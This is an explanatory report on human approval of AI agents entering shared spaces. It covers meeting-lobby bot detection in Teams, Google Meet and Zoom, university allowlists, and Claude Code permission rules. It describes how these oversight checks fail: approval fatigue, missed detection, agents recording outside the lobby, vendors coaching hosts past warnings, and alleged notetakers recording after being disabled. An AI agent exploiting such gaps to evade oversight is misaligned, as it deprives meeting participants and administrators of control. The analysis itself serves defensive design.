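# Human approval of AI agents entering shared spaces, and how it fails

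## What an admission check is

An admission check is a step at which someone or something decides whether an AI agent may enter a space that several people share, such as a video meeting, a wiki, a software project or a company workspace. An agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself on behalf of a person or organisation. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent works as a loop in which the system plans a step, carries it out with its tools, takes in the outcome and starts again.

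A customer described a typical case in Teams, Microsoft's video-meeting program, to the company (Microsoft, 2025). A guest from another organisation had joined an internal meeting, and a note-taking bot linked to the guest's calendar had come in too, without the organiser's knowledge. The bot follows its owner into other organisations' meetings as an anonymous participant and transcribes them. The customer wanted a prompt that would let organisers approve or deny such a bot, and Teams now has one. According to Microsoft's *Manage external bots and their access to meetings hosted in your organization*, any external bot that Teams detects waits outside the meeting by default until an organiser explicitly admits it.

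Suppose the same guest comes back with the check in place. The guest is the agent's sponsor, the person or organisation that brings it and benefits from its entry. The organiser is the gatekeeper, who decides whether to admit it (elsewhere the gatekeeper may be a group or a program). The agent's entry also affects the others in the meeting, from both companies, but nobody asks them about it. According to the University of Oregon's *Understanding External Meeting Assistant Bot Detection in Microsoft Teams*, participants who are not the organiser generally will not manage bots and may notice only a short delay. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, calls such people non-users. They do not operate the assistant, but it takes in their speech or other information about them, or its actions affect them. The effects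 can be serious. Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer who appears in ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), will not discuss anything substantive until the notetaker is off, because a conversation that reaches an outside company may lose its legal privilege.

A US court is considering a dispute over whether a meeting host can consent to recording on everyone else's behalf. Michigan Public's *Class-action suit claims Otter AI secretly records private work conversations* (2025) reports on a proposed class action alleging that Otter.ai's notetaker typically asks the host for permission to record but by default does not ask the other participants. Otter replied that it merely provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host, according to law firm Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive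 Dismissal* (2026). In August 2026 the judge let the core wiretapping and privacy claims proceed and dismissed the computer-hacking claims, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She found it plausible that Otter had kept and used the conversations for its own purposes, including developing machine-learning models. The ruling means only that the complaint is sufficient to proceed. If the allegations are true, however, the notetaker had two sponsors, the account holder and the vendor, and a host who admitted it may have considered only one of them.

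### From arrival to removal

An agent's visit to a shared space runs through seven steps, and the check can fail at any of them.

1. Arrival: the agent reaches the place where the check operates. An agent can also get at the contents of the space without going near the check, as a suit of July 2026 alleges of Granola, a notetaker that captures audio from its user's own computer and so never appears as a participant.
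2. Recognition: someone or something identifies the newcomer as an agent. Detection can miss an agent or mistake a person for one, and Microsoft acknowledges both errors in Teams.
3. Request: the gatekeeper receives a question, with some information about the agent. The question may leave out what the agent will do with the material it collects, or it may never come; the Otter complaint alleges that when a host has linked a meeting account to the service, the notetaker may join without anyone's affirmative consent, the host's included.
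4. Decision: the gatekeeper admits or refuses. The failure here is rubber-stamping, which means approving without a review that could have led to refusal.
5. Enforcement: software or people carry out the decision. A refusal may have no effect, and the plaintiffs against Otter say that recording went on even after participants had tried to disable the notetaker, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US privacy claims against Otter.ai* (2026).
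6. Conduct inside: the agent does its work. It may do things that the gatekeeper never had in mind: one engineer said that Otter had sent him a transcript of what investors discussed after he left their call, and the contents killed the deal, in Michigan Public's account.
7. Removal: the agent leaves, or someone puts it out. It may return under a fresh identity, and removal comes too late for whatever it has already sent, since an organisation cannot by itself reverse a transfer of data to another organisation, as Reid and colleagues point out.

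Human judgement enters mainly at the fourth step. An organiser who reads every request carefully still has no say over an agent that slipped past the first three steps, and her refusal has no effect if the fifth fails. The check can therefore fail even when the organiser is careful.

### Four forms of check

Admission checks differ mostly in who decides and when. A lobby is a holding area where an entrant waits until a host admits or refuses it, so the host has to decide when the entrant arrives, often just before the meeting starts.

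An allowlist is a list of entrants or actions that someone has accepted in advance, and everything else is refused or sent for review. (A denylist does the reverse and lets through whatever is not on it.) Both are examples of standing rules (such as "allow", "ask" or "never"), which a person sets once and a system applies to later cases. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes having a supervising program enforce an allowlist. The program, which already mediates every connection that an organisation's own agents open, would refuse to relay an exchange with any outside agent that presents no valid proof of registration. This is attractive because the rule would work without the outside party's cooperation, but proof of registration identifies an agent without establishing how it will behave.

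Community review is slower. Members of a wiki or an open-source project read an application, perhaps watch a trial run, and decide together whether the agent may operate there.

The remaining form is the confirmation prompt, a message that pauses a process until a person approves or refuses. It can control admission, as when an employee clicks to connect an agent to the company's workspace. But agents mostly raise prompts about single actions, such as deleting a file or sending a message, and approving an action is a different kind of decision from admitting an agent.

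### Approving an entrant and approving an action

In the approval sequence that *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes, the software pauses an action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. The reviewer judges one specific action that is about to happen.

A gatekeeper decides on an agent's entry less often than she would if she had to approve each of its actions. One approval can cover an hour's meeting or years of edits on a wiki. She gets fewer prompts, but a mistake lasts longer and she gets little practice.

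Someone who approves an agent's entry also approves conduct that nobody has seen yet. Leonardo Borges, a software builder, put a personalised agent called Liv into his own WhatsApp and Signal groups for two months, and twelve interviews with group members followed. Drawing on this, *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) concludes that consent to an agent's presence differs from consent to its processing of the messages. People who accept "an AI in the chat" tend to picture something like ChatGPT, whose memory is about the user and visible to them. Liv could keep every message and image in a store that one member of the group owned. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby; nobody had explained to her that the photo was now in that store. The evidence is one builder's account of his own friends, so it cannot show how common the misunderstanding is.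 But the difference between the two kinds of consent follows from how the agent keeps its data, so it does not depend on the sample size.

Admitting an agent to a shared space also differs from approving a single action in who bears the result. When a coding agent asks to run a command, the person who answers is usually the person it works for. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such requests blur the line between user and overseer. A single action can hurt outsiders too, but an agent's entry into a shared space normally affects other people, even without an attacker. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a paper on an agent that people host on their own machines, describes a hypothetical student who asks a laboratory's shared agent to remember a medical appointment on Friday afternoon. If another student later asks the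 agent who is free on Friday, the private detail may shape its answer unless someone has configured the agent to keep the two students' information separate.

One meeting can use both kinds of approval. *Jarvis* (2026) presents an agent that listens to a group discussion on Zoom, reads a document the group has uploaded, and speaks. Participants learn that the agent is there, and joining the meeting counts as their consent. In hand-raise mode, the agent must also wait for the group's permission each time before it speaks. But only the initial consent covers listening, and participants have no equivalent button for refusing it.

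The 2026 experiments on how people answer agents' requests mostly concern single actions. They are good evidence about how much attention people pay to requests, but weaker evidence about decisions to let an agent into a shared space, where the gatekeeper faces fewer requests and knows less about what each will lead to.

### Approval as oversight

Either kind of approval counts as human oversight, which Mitchell and colleagues define as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. An approve-or-reject gate fits this definition well because nothing happens until a person has had a chance to stop it, and there is a record of who approved it. In the usual terms, set out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the gate is control "in the loop", where a person approves each decision. A person "on the loop" monitors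 and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

Companies that make agents have built more elaborate versions of the gate. OpenAI designed Operator, its web-browsing agent, to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, to require the user to supervise it actively on sensitive sites such as email, and to decline some high-risk operations. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask the user to confirm an action or hand back control so the user can change the details. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer edit a proposed action as well as approve or reject it. In all of these systems, the agent pauses before a consequential step, a person sees structured information about it, and the agent continues only after an explicit, recorded decision.

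AI companies also report that these checks become less effective with use. In their responses to a US government consultation on agent security, Anthropic and Perplexity both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, in which users get used to the prompts and begin to approve them without scrutiny. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks that wear reviewers down or show them a harmless-looking summary.

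Approval fatigue involves effects that psychologists and safety researchers knew about long before AI agents existed. Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. Alert fatigue is declining attention to alerts when there are many and most need no action. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, and it matters most when the gatekeeper sees only a software-written summary of the agent.

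The volume of actions also limits what people can approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" for an agent that plans and acts across a long task. If people stop approving every action, they rely more on the decision to let the agent in and on whatever limits come with it.

### What it means for a check to constrain

A check constrains agents if it causes those the gatekeeper should refuse to stay out or behave differently. Which agents the gatekeeper should refuse depends on the rules and interests of the people who share the space, and two companies in one meeting may disagree about these. Suppose a sponsor switches off a notetaker's audio recording so that the organiser will accept it. The check has constrained that agent, although the log shows only an admission. The log would show the same entry if the organiser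 admitted every bot without looking, in which case her check would constrain nothing.

A recorded click is therefore not enough. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the right to intervene, and a way to change what happens next. Without these, approval is largely a formality. The Teams organiser has the last two, since she may refuse the bot and has a button to do so. But her only evidence is a label and a general reminder of the risk, and she has only the time she can spare while people wait for the meeting to begin.

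An ordinary admission log does not contain the quantities needed to tell whether a check constrains agents. Coverage is the share of unwelcome agents that both reach the check and appear there as agents. The refusal rate is the share of recognised unwelcome agents, or actions, that the gatekeeper refuses. A gatekeeper who turns everyone away has a perfect refusal rate but makes the meeting useless, so the false refusal rate is also needed, which is the share of acceptable agents or actions that the gatekeeper refuses.

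Unwelcome agents may be too rare, or too hard to identify afterwards, for anyone to estimate the refusal rate from daily use. A planted test avoids this problem. Someone inserts a harmless request that looks like one the gatekeeper should refuse, then records whether the gatekeeper refuses it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends experiments of this type for the supervision of agents, to measure whether a person detects a planted error and how supervision quality changes with fatigue and the number of things going on at once.

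## Meeting lobbies

A notetaker bot can turn up at a meeting without anyone having decided to bring it. When Microsoft announced new Teams controls in June 2026, it described users who connected a third-party service to one meeting and then found its bot joining later ones automatically. The host who sees the bot in the lobby is then the first person to consider whether it belongs in that meeting, and she has to decide while people are arriving.

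A host who admits an AI agent to a meeting may be admitting more than a notetaker. Claude Meetings, which Anthropic launched as a beta in November 2026, joins Google Meet calls as a participant. It answers questions asked aloud or in the chat and works on documents and whiteboards during the discussion, according to Sugue (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls*.

### From join request to removal in Teams

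Microsoft Teams tries to recognise bots as they join. Microsoft's *Identify external bots joining your Teams meetings* (2026) says the detection logic analyses metadata about the join attempt. The company's guide for administrators adds that the system combines infrastructure and behavioural signals. Neither document lists the signals. A public list would help bot makers avoid detection, but without one outsiders have little basis for judging how well it works.

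The new system replaces a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for software. The organiser now has to act, instead of the newcomer having to solve a puzzle.

Teams holds detected bots in the lobby, even if the organiser has allowed guests to join directly. The lobby list shows ordinary participants under "Waiting" and detected bots under "Suspected threats". Before this change, a bot with a name like "Fireflies Notetaker" could look like any other attendee, according to UC Today's *Microsoft Teams to Block External Bots Automatically as AI Notetaker Crackdown Hardens*.

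The bot's entry has no one-click "Admit" button, and Teams shows the organiser a confirmation prompt with a reminder of the risk. Teams also warns an organiser who chooses "Admit all" while a bot is waiting. Microsoft's *Identify bots joining your Teams meetings* (2026) explains that bots must be admitted separately so that nobody accepts one by accident. The extra step should work well against such accidents, but it helps less when an organiser has noticed the bot and cannot tell whether to accept it, because the reminder does not include where that bot sends its recordings.

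An admitted bot stays marked as an unverified participant, according to Topedia's *Meeting Bot Detection in Microsoft Teams* (2026), a system engineer's account of the feature. The organiser can remove the bot at any point in the meeting.

### Settings and the people who may admit

An administrator decides how Teams treats external bots, either for the whole organisation or for particular users and groups. Topedia lists three values for the setting:

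- `AllowAllBots` switches detection off, so bots appear like any other external participant. (Microsoft's own guide calls this value `AllowBots`.)
- `RequireApprovalWhenDetected` sends detected bots to the lobby until someone admits them. This is the default.
- `BlockDetectedBots` keeps detected bots out of the meeting altogether.

In *Notetaking Bots Controlled by New Teams Meeting Policy*, Redmond (2026) queried the default policy in August and found that it had the approval setting. Some organisations did not have the feature yet. Microsoft began the general rollout in early June and postponed its completion several times, finally to the end of October 2026, so for much of the year two companies using Teams could have had quite different lobbies.

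The setting applies to ordinary meetings but not to webinars or town halls, and it covers only bots from outside the organisation. Agents that an organisation manages itself, or has registered in its own Microsoft directory, are exempt. The host's organisation controls the setting, so an employee who attends a customer's meeting depends on what the customer's administrator has chosen, however strict her own company is.

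Depending on how the organiser has set up the meeting, presenters may also be able to admit people from the lobby. Microsoft advises limiting this to organisers and co-organisers so that nobody bypasses the scrutiny. Otherwise, a presenter who brought a bot can admit it even if the organiser has never considered it.

Microsoft is also testing a way for bots to identify themselves. Under its Teams Bot Identification Program, a software company registers its bot and includes a marker in the bot's join requests. Teams then recognises the bot as a known participant and lists it under "Waiting", alongside the people, instead of under "Suspected threats". In June the trial involved a small number of software makers. Registration would give honest vendors a reason to declare their bots, which should improve detection. But Microsoft has not judged whether the bot is suitable for the meeting, and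 an organiser could easily read the "Waiting" heading as a sign that it has.

### Missed bots and people marked as bots

Microsoft relies partly on users to correct both of the detection errors it acknowledges. One error, in which Teams marks a person as a bot, is much easier to notice than the other, because the person has to wait in the lobby and will probably complain. The organiser can admit them and choose "This is not a bot", which restores their ordinary status for that meeting only. Microsoft reviews these corrections and uses them to tune the detection.

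A missed bot looks like an ordinary guest. Microsoft asks people to report missed bots, but they have to notice them first, and the new labels may make that less likely. Organisers used to seeing bots under a separate heading could reasonably assume that everybody under "Waiting" is a person or a registered bot. Microsoft's notice attributes some misses to the bots' "intrinsic behavior", so the company does not expect to catch all of them.

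Microsoft describes the accuracy and coverage of its detection as high but gives no figures for either. In June it was still considering administrator reports and audit logs on the detection and presence of bots. Without these, an organisation would struggle even to count the bots its hosts had admitted. A log of detected bots would still omit any that Teams missed.

### Google Meet and refusal by default

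Google has twice redesigned Meet's lobby to make fewer demands on the host. In 2023 it moved join requests from a large dialog box to the side panel that lists participants, where hosts could take their time. Google (2023) acknowledged that users could feel pressed to accept or refuse quickly just to dismiss the dialog box.

Google's March 2026 redesign sorts requests to join into two queues (Google, 2026). One is for ordinary requests, and the other is for connections where the host is "more likely to need a closer look" before deciding. The default action in the second queue is to deny entry, but hosts can still admit people. Google says it wants to make large volumes of requests easier to handle and reduce the attention and time they take. Companies and people with personal accounts both get the feature, and administrators cannot control it.

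Bots usually go into the review queue. A help page from Avoma, which sells a notetaker, shows its bot listed under "With potential risks" and labeled "Appears to be a bot". The command to admit it is in a three-dot menu. According to UC Today's *Google Meet Launches Update to Better Screen Suspicious Bots*, this screening reverses hosts' usual practice of admitting people by default and turning them away only if something looks suspicious.

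Accounts differ on what happens when the host does nothing. UC Today reports that Meet automatically denies these requests unless the host intervenes, and Claap, another notetaker vendor, lists automatic denial among the problems its customers may have. Google's announcement mentions only a suggested default. In either case, the bot stays out unless someone acts to admit it.

### Zoom and the user behind the app

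Zoom relies more on the host to recognise bots. It recommends its waiting room for keeping out uninvited automated tools but does not label them separately. If an administrator has switched on guest labels, a bot from outside appears as a guest, like anyone who has dialled in by phone or has not signed in. The host can admit entrants one by one or press "Admit All", and Zoom's guide has no mention of a separate warning about bots at that point. The host can also remove an entrant and block it from trying again.

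On Zoom, an organisation can let people from its own account or from trusted domains skip the waiting room, which leaves the host fewer entrants to review. This should help her concentrate on strangers, but it also means nobody reviews anything that arrives through a trusted domain.

A further safeguard after entry is an icon that appears in the meeting window when an automated tool starts to access the audio, chat, shared files or other content. Users can click it to see which tools are active, what each one can access and who is using it. Unlike a lobby, the icon informs people other than the host, but it appears only when the tool is already receiving content.

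The larger change concerns apps that join meetings outside their own account. Since 2 March 2026, according to Zoom's *FAQ*, an app that joins such a meeting as an automated participant has needed a credential tied to a user who has authorised the app and is already in the meeting. When that user leaves, the app's session ends, and it can return only with another authorised participant. Zoom made the change, according to its *Requiring authorization for meetings joined outside of an app's account*, because anonymous apps made it hard for participants to understand why an app was in their meeting and for administrators to manage their organisation's policies.

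Zoom's rule would have helped in the case of the engineer who received a transcript of what investors discussed after he left their call. The notetaker would have had to leave with him unless someone else there had also authorised it. The rule also gives the host someone to ask about the bot, which a name in a list or a warning does not.

Some vendors object to Zoom's new rule. In July 2026, Meeting BaaS, which supplies recording and transcription bots, asked Zoom for an exemption in a forum thread titled *Anonymous Join Exception*. Its customers are often guests in other companies' meetings, and it argued that its bot identifies itself and joins with the customer's consent, much as a human guest would. Under the rule, the bot cannot wait in the waiting room before its customer arrives or reliably record from the beginning. Zoom refused. The complaint about missed openings is fair, but the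 other people in the meeting have not consented to the bot.

Zoom also offers developers a media stream that sends meeting content to an app without adding a participant. The host has to authorise the stream, and the app's name appears on the user's video tile. The stream can continue after the host who authorised it has left.

### How much attention each lobby needs

The three lobbies suit different hosts. In Teams, the organiser has to notice the bot and think about it, and the extra prompt is meant to slow her down. Google's lobby is designed for a host with little attention to spare, so it makes refusal the easy choice. A Zoom host needs to know who should be in the meeting, because an unfamiliar name may be her only clue that a bot is trying to join.

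| | Teams | Google Meet | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What marks out a bot in the lobby | "Suspected threats" heading | "With potential risks" heading | Its name, and a guest label if switched on |
| How the host lets it in | Admits it separately and confirms | Opens a menu and chooses "Admit entry" | Admits it singly or with "Admit All" |
| If the host ignores it | It stays outside | It stays outside, with refusal as the default | It stays outside if the waiting room is on |

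Inattentive hosts can let detected bots in by approving requests without reading them, or keep them all out by never looking at the lobby. The first mistake worries security staff more, but the second also causes trouble. Recall, a supplier of meeting bots, explains in *Troubleshooting whether the bot was in the waiting room* why its customers' bots sometimes never get into a Meet call. The host may have been absent when the bot arrived, or joined after it had stopped waiting. Sometimes an assistant created the meeting, and nobody on the call could see the request. Nobody refused these bots, so a count of bots that failed to get in would overstate how much screening the hosts did. Microsoft's advice to let only organisers and co-organisers admit participants can also keep out bots that people in the meeting want, because fewer people are available to admit them.

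Even a host who checks the lobby has only the opening seconds of a call to decide whom to admit. UC Today notes that a large organisation may hold thousands of meetings a day.

It is unclear how often hosts admit the right bots and refuse the others. Microsoft, Google and Zoom describe their controls but report no trial in which hosts faced bots they should have refused. The complaints from vendors show that the new designs make it harder for bots to get in, but not whether the bots kept out were unwelcome. A controlled study would randomly assign hosts to different lobby designs, send in both welcome and unwelcome bots, and compare how many of each got in. Without such results, the case for any of these designs rests on plausible reasoning and on experiments with other kinds of warning.

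### When "potential risk" becomes routine

Vendors responded to Google's change by telling customers how to get their notetakers admitted. Avoma's help page calls the "potential risks" label "not a cause for concern". It says the label does not reflect an actual threat, because Google applies it to any non-human participant, and then explains how to find the command that admits the bot. Airspeed, another vendor, says that its notetaker is safe to admit and that all bots may be flagged. Claap calls the default refusal "just a suggestion".

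The vendors have an interest in this advice, since a notetaker that cannot join a meeting is worthless to its buyer. One customer of the supplier Nylas complained in *Google Meet flagging Nylas Notetaker as "Potential Risk"* that Meet was encouraging people to deny the bot and obscuring the option to admit it, which is roughly what Google intends the design to do.

But the vendors are partly right. Suppose a host sees 100 bots in a year and would refuse five of them if she knew all the facts. If all 100 carry the same flag, she can tell them from people but can't tell which five to refuse. Judging by the flag alone, each bot has a five per cent chance of being unwelcome. If she admits the first 30 and nothing bad seems to happen, she has some reason, apart from habituation, to pay less attention to the next one.

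A high proportion of bots may well be welcome. *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that three out of four professionals were using an AI notetaker in work meetings, according to a 2025 survey of IT and business leaders by the meeting-software company Fellow.ai. Fellow.ai has an interest in the market, and people who use a notetaker may not be happy with everyone else's. Still, a warning that appears on such a widely used tool is likely to seem routine.

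Google's reason for the flag still holds despite this objection, because it does not depend on the bot being malicious. Google wants the host to take a closer look, and a host may have good grounds for refusing even a perfectly secure notetaker. For example, the discussion may be confidential, or other people in the call may not want an outside company to have a transcript. Avoma's description of its bot as trusted and secure does not settle whether the host should admit it to a particular meeting.

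Airspeed suggests verifying the bot by checking that its name matches what the organisation expects, such as the company's name followed by "Notetaker". This may help a host recognise a tool she was already expecting, but a displayed name is poor evidence of who operates a bot. Airspeed also expects the default refusal to be temporary, although Google's announcement gave no end date.

A more useful label could show the host who brought the bot, whether the recording leaves the platform, and whether the host's organisation has approved the vendor. Zoom's link between app and user identifies who brought the bot. Microsoft has said it is exploring allowlists of approved bots, which would cover vendor approval. None of the three lobbies seems to show the host where the recording will go, which is what most objections to notetakers are about.

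### Agents that never appear in the lobby

A lobby can stop software only if it arrives as a separate participant, or at least a recognisable one. Software that joins through a participant's own account may look like that person. Zoom distinguishes between credentials for an app and credentials for a person, and it lets a developer's software join as a user who has authorised it. This has legitimate uses, such as building Zoom meetings into a company's website. But the host sees a person's name in the list and has no particular reason to ask whether software is behind it.

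Recording on a participant's own device bypasses the lobby. The suit against Granola concerns software of this type, and a separate device on the desk can do the same. ABC News reports that other attendees would not necessarily know that someone was recording. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, could offer no remedy beyond courtesy: "You hope the other person would tell you that they're doing that". Lobby settings cannot prevent this kind of recording because the person doing it appears on the platform as an ordinary participant.

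The platforms' own tools are another exception. According to Avoma, Meet's warning does not apply when an organisation records through Google Meet itself, and Teams does not screen an organisation's internal agents. These exceptions make sense if the main fear is data leaving the organisation. A guest from another company might disagree, since the host's built-in transcription also records what the guest says.

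These gaps make a strict lobby harder to assess. If outside bots become difficult to admit, some of their users may stop recording, and others may switch to tools that record on the device. The lobby's figures would look better in both cases, but in the second, the people in the meeting would be worse off because they could no longer see the notetaker in the participant list and object to it.

Vendors can also restrict which meetings their agents join. According to *What Claude Meetings means for your team's plan* (Owen, 2026), Claude Meetings does not join calls with external guests unless an administrator authorises it, and it leaves automatically if an external guest joins. This protects outsiders without relying on anyone to notice the agent. But the protection lasts only as long as the vendor keeps the rule, and an administrator can waive it without consulting the guest.

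### Disputes over notetakers

Corporate lawyers have begun ejecting AI notetakers before meetings start, according to a New York Times report that PYMNTS summarises. They worry partly that the transcripts could be used as evidence. A person who takes minutes leaves out jokes, stray remarks and statements that the speaker corrected a moment later, but a transcript keeps them. The other side in a lawsuit can demand the transcript along with other documents on the disputed topic. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports that lawyers for employees now routinely ask for meeting recordings, transcripts and summaries.

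The loss of legal privilege that Justin Daniels fears has a recent parallel. ABC News reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a criminal defendant to give prosecutors documents he had created for his lawyers, because he had already shared them with Claude. The case involved a chatbot, not a notetaker, so it is only an indication of how courts might treat a meeting transcript. In December 2025, the New York City Bar Association issued a formal opinion on the ethics of using AI to record and transcribe.

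Amy Dufrane, who heads HRCI, a body that certifies human-resources staff, thinks companies should not use AI notetakers at all. Privacy advocates worry that vendors, without consent, create voiceprints that identify people by the sound of their speech. Some technology companies resell data from their notetaking tools or use confidential transcripts to train models. A host deciding whether to admit a notetaker from the lobby can hardly check for any of these practices.

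Refusing a bot can also be awkward. A host may read the warning carefully, believe it, and still admit the notetaker because it belongs to an important client. A more prominent warning would not help her much, since she did not overlook the first one, but a rule she could blame might. Dufrane suggests telling the other side that company policy does not allow recording, so that a salesperson who wants to make a good impression doesn't have to be the "bad guy".

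A partial refusal is sometimes easier than a full one. ABC News mentions that people can allow the notetaker for most of a meeting and switch it off at the end for delicate subjects. They still get notes and can judge each topic as it comes up, but somebody has to remember to switch the bot off.

### Blocking detected bots outright

Microsoft's newest setting, `BlockDetectedBots`, removes the decision from the host. Teams blocks any external bot it has identified, without asking anyone in the meeting to approve it. The setting is off by default, and administrators can enable it for selected users or groups. A legal department could therefore block bots while the sales team continued to decide case by case.

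The rollout has run late. In August, Redmond understood from Microsoft's announcement that general availability would be complete by the end of September 2026. The 3 November version of Microsoft's *Admin policy to automatically block identified external meeting bots from joining meetings* (2026) put the start of the worldwide rollout in early October and its expected finish at the end of November. If that schedule held, organisations everywhere can now switch the option on. Microsoft recommends trying it with a pilot group first.

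When an administrator blocks external bots, a hurried host no longer has to spot them in the opening seconds of a call, and a salesperson who would be embarrassed to refuse one can truthfully say that the company does not allow it. Blocking can also keep out useful tools, a risk that TechRadar's *Microsoft Teams administrators finally get the option to block external bots* points out. Someone who relies on an external transcription service to follow a conversation could lose it in every meeting under the policy. Until Microsoft adds the allowlist it has been considering, an administrator who wants to accept one external bot and refuse the rest has to leave the choice to hosts.

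Automatic blocking also depends more on accurate detection than the approval setting does. A bot that Teams fails to detect gets in under either setting. But when Teams mistakes a person for a bot under the approval setting, the organiser can see that person in the lobby, let them in and correct the label. Under the blocking setting, the person may not reach the lobby, and Microsoft's notice describes no way for the organiser to correct the mistake.

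## Allowlists and standing rules

The bluntest standing rule an administrator can set is to block every detected bot. Organisations that want to admit some agents and not others need a list, which someone has to write and keep up to date. Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) changed the kind of list it uses in March 2026.

The university's Zoom support team used to block apps one at a time, as it identified each as a potential threat. The number of such apps was growing fast, so the team decided it would be more practical to list approved apps and block the rest (VCU, 2026). From 12 March, only authorised apps could join university-hosted meetings. The team was mainly worried about notetakers that join as participants and store recordings outside the university's Zoom environment. It approved no outside notetaking app, so anyone who wanted AI summaries had to use Zoom's AI Companion. People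 who have developed an app for another purpose can ask the team to add it, and the team consults the information security office.

Under the old denylist, a new notetaker could join VCU meetings until staff found out about it, whereas the allowlist keeps it out until someone asks for it. Staff no longer have to keep track of every new app, because the people who want one already know which one it is. However, useful new tools also have to wait.

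If nobody updates the lists, a denylist lets in more unwelcome bots as new ones appear, while an allowlist keeps out more useful tools. Users of those tools will probably complain, so staff hear about the mistake, but they are much less likely to hear about an old allowlist entry that they should have deleted.

VCU gave no count of bots before or after the change, so the effect of the change on meetings is unclear. The list covers apps that use Zoom's software development kit, and it cannot stop someone from recording on their own laptop.

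Other universities have set different limits. UW–Madison blocked six named AI services from its Zoom meetings, and its IT staff periodically review the list and add more. The University of Alaska scheduled a much broader block for 16 March, four days after VCU's (*Zoom*, 2026). It cited US privacy law on student and health records and allowed only one configuration of Zoom's own assistant.

A university's written policy can also be stricter than its software. Minnesota State University, Mankato's *Using AI Tools in Virtual Meetings for Employees* describes a block on Otter.ai, Fireflies.ai and Read.ai that took effect across the wider Minnesota State system of colleges and universities in July 2025. The page also tells employees to remove any other meeting tool that isn't on the approved list, even if it isn't blocked. The policy is therefore an allowlist, but the software enforces only a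 three-name denylist. Keeping out other unapproved notetakers depends on employees knowing and following the policy.

### What an entry names

Software can apply an allowlist only if it can match the arriving agent to an entry. An entry may name an app, a publisher, an account, a command, or a type of consequence such as spending money, and each choice leads to different mistakes.

VCU's entries name apps. Cal Poly's *How to Prevent and Remove Unapproved (AI) Apps and Tools* instead tells hosts to block accounts by internet domain, and suggests the domains of three notetaker companies. This should block a bot that signs in under its maker's domain, but presumably not one that joins under a customer's account or without signing in.

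Zoom requires an outside app to join on behalf of an authorised user, so an allowlist could in principle take account of that user as well as the app. But software may start enforcing a rule well after its official date. The vendor Meeting BaaS wrote in *Anonymous Join Exception* that its anonymous joins had worked until about 7 July 2026, some four months after the requirement took effect.

Coding agents have the most detailed lists. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a developer's computer through a program called Bash. The developer can write rules that allow commands, deny them, or make Claude Code ask first. A rule can name one exact command or use an asterisk to cover a group of related commands. `Bash(git log *)` permits only the command that displays a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` permits everything the version-control program Git can do. A rule can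 also cover every tool from one outside server, which works much like approving a publisher.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even when another matching rule is more specific. If a developer denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service but allows one that only lists files, the agent still cannot list the files. This order is cautious, but it causes some unnecessary refusals.

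Rules of this kind compare text, so they can miss a program when the agent calls it in a different form. Literal matching is therefore much safer in an allowlist, where a miss usually causes an unnecessary prompt, than in a denylist, where a miss can let the forbidden program run. Anthropic warns that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". For a firmer limit it recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files and network connections that a command can reach, however the agent words it.

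People without technical training would probably rather write rules about consequences than about commands, but applying such rules requires working out which consequences each tool can have. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that uses a language model to infer these consequences from each tool's name and description. On a set of 120 tools that deliberately included ambiguous ones, a simulated "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user changed these figures to 11% and 7%. Yan concluded that the program was not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

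How an allowlist handles unlisted newcomers can matter as much as its entries. VCU's system refuses them. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user for approval of most commands that no rule covers, but runs a built-in set of read-only commands without prompting. If a list refers everything unlisted to a person, it is in practice only as strict as that person's answers.

### Who may add an entry

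Under Tufts University's *Zoom Integration Policy and Review Process at Tufts*, users request apps and the technology department decides whether to approve them. The department considers privacy, security, and whether the app duplicates something the university already has. This takes longer than letting users approve their own apps, but people who want an app have an interest in approving it.

Administrators also need to know whose agents a list covers. Zoom's *Administrative Settings for Automated Meeting Tools* explains that prohibiting a tool stops an organisation's own users from using it on their account, but does not stop an outsider's copy from joining their meetings. A separate setting controls which apps may join the organisation's meetings as participants. An administrator who used only the first control could easily think she had blocked guests' notetakers too.

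When a developer answers a Claude Code prompt about a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the software saves an allowlist rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Teams can also keep a shared settings file with the project's code, so one developer's rule may apply to the whole team.

An organisation can impose rules centrally, but users can override some of them. According to the University of Vermont, users cannot override a centrally managed deny rule in Claude Code. But the sandbox's lists of readable files combine entries from several sources, and permission to read a file overrides a prohibition, so users can widen their own access.

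### How lists widen

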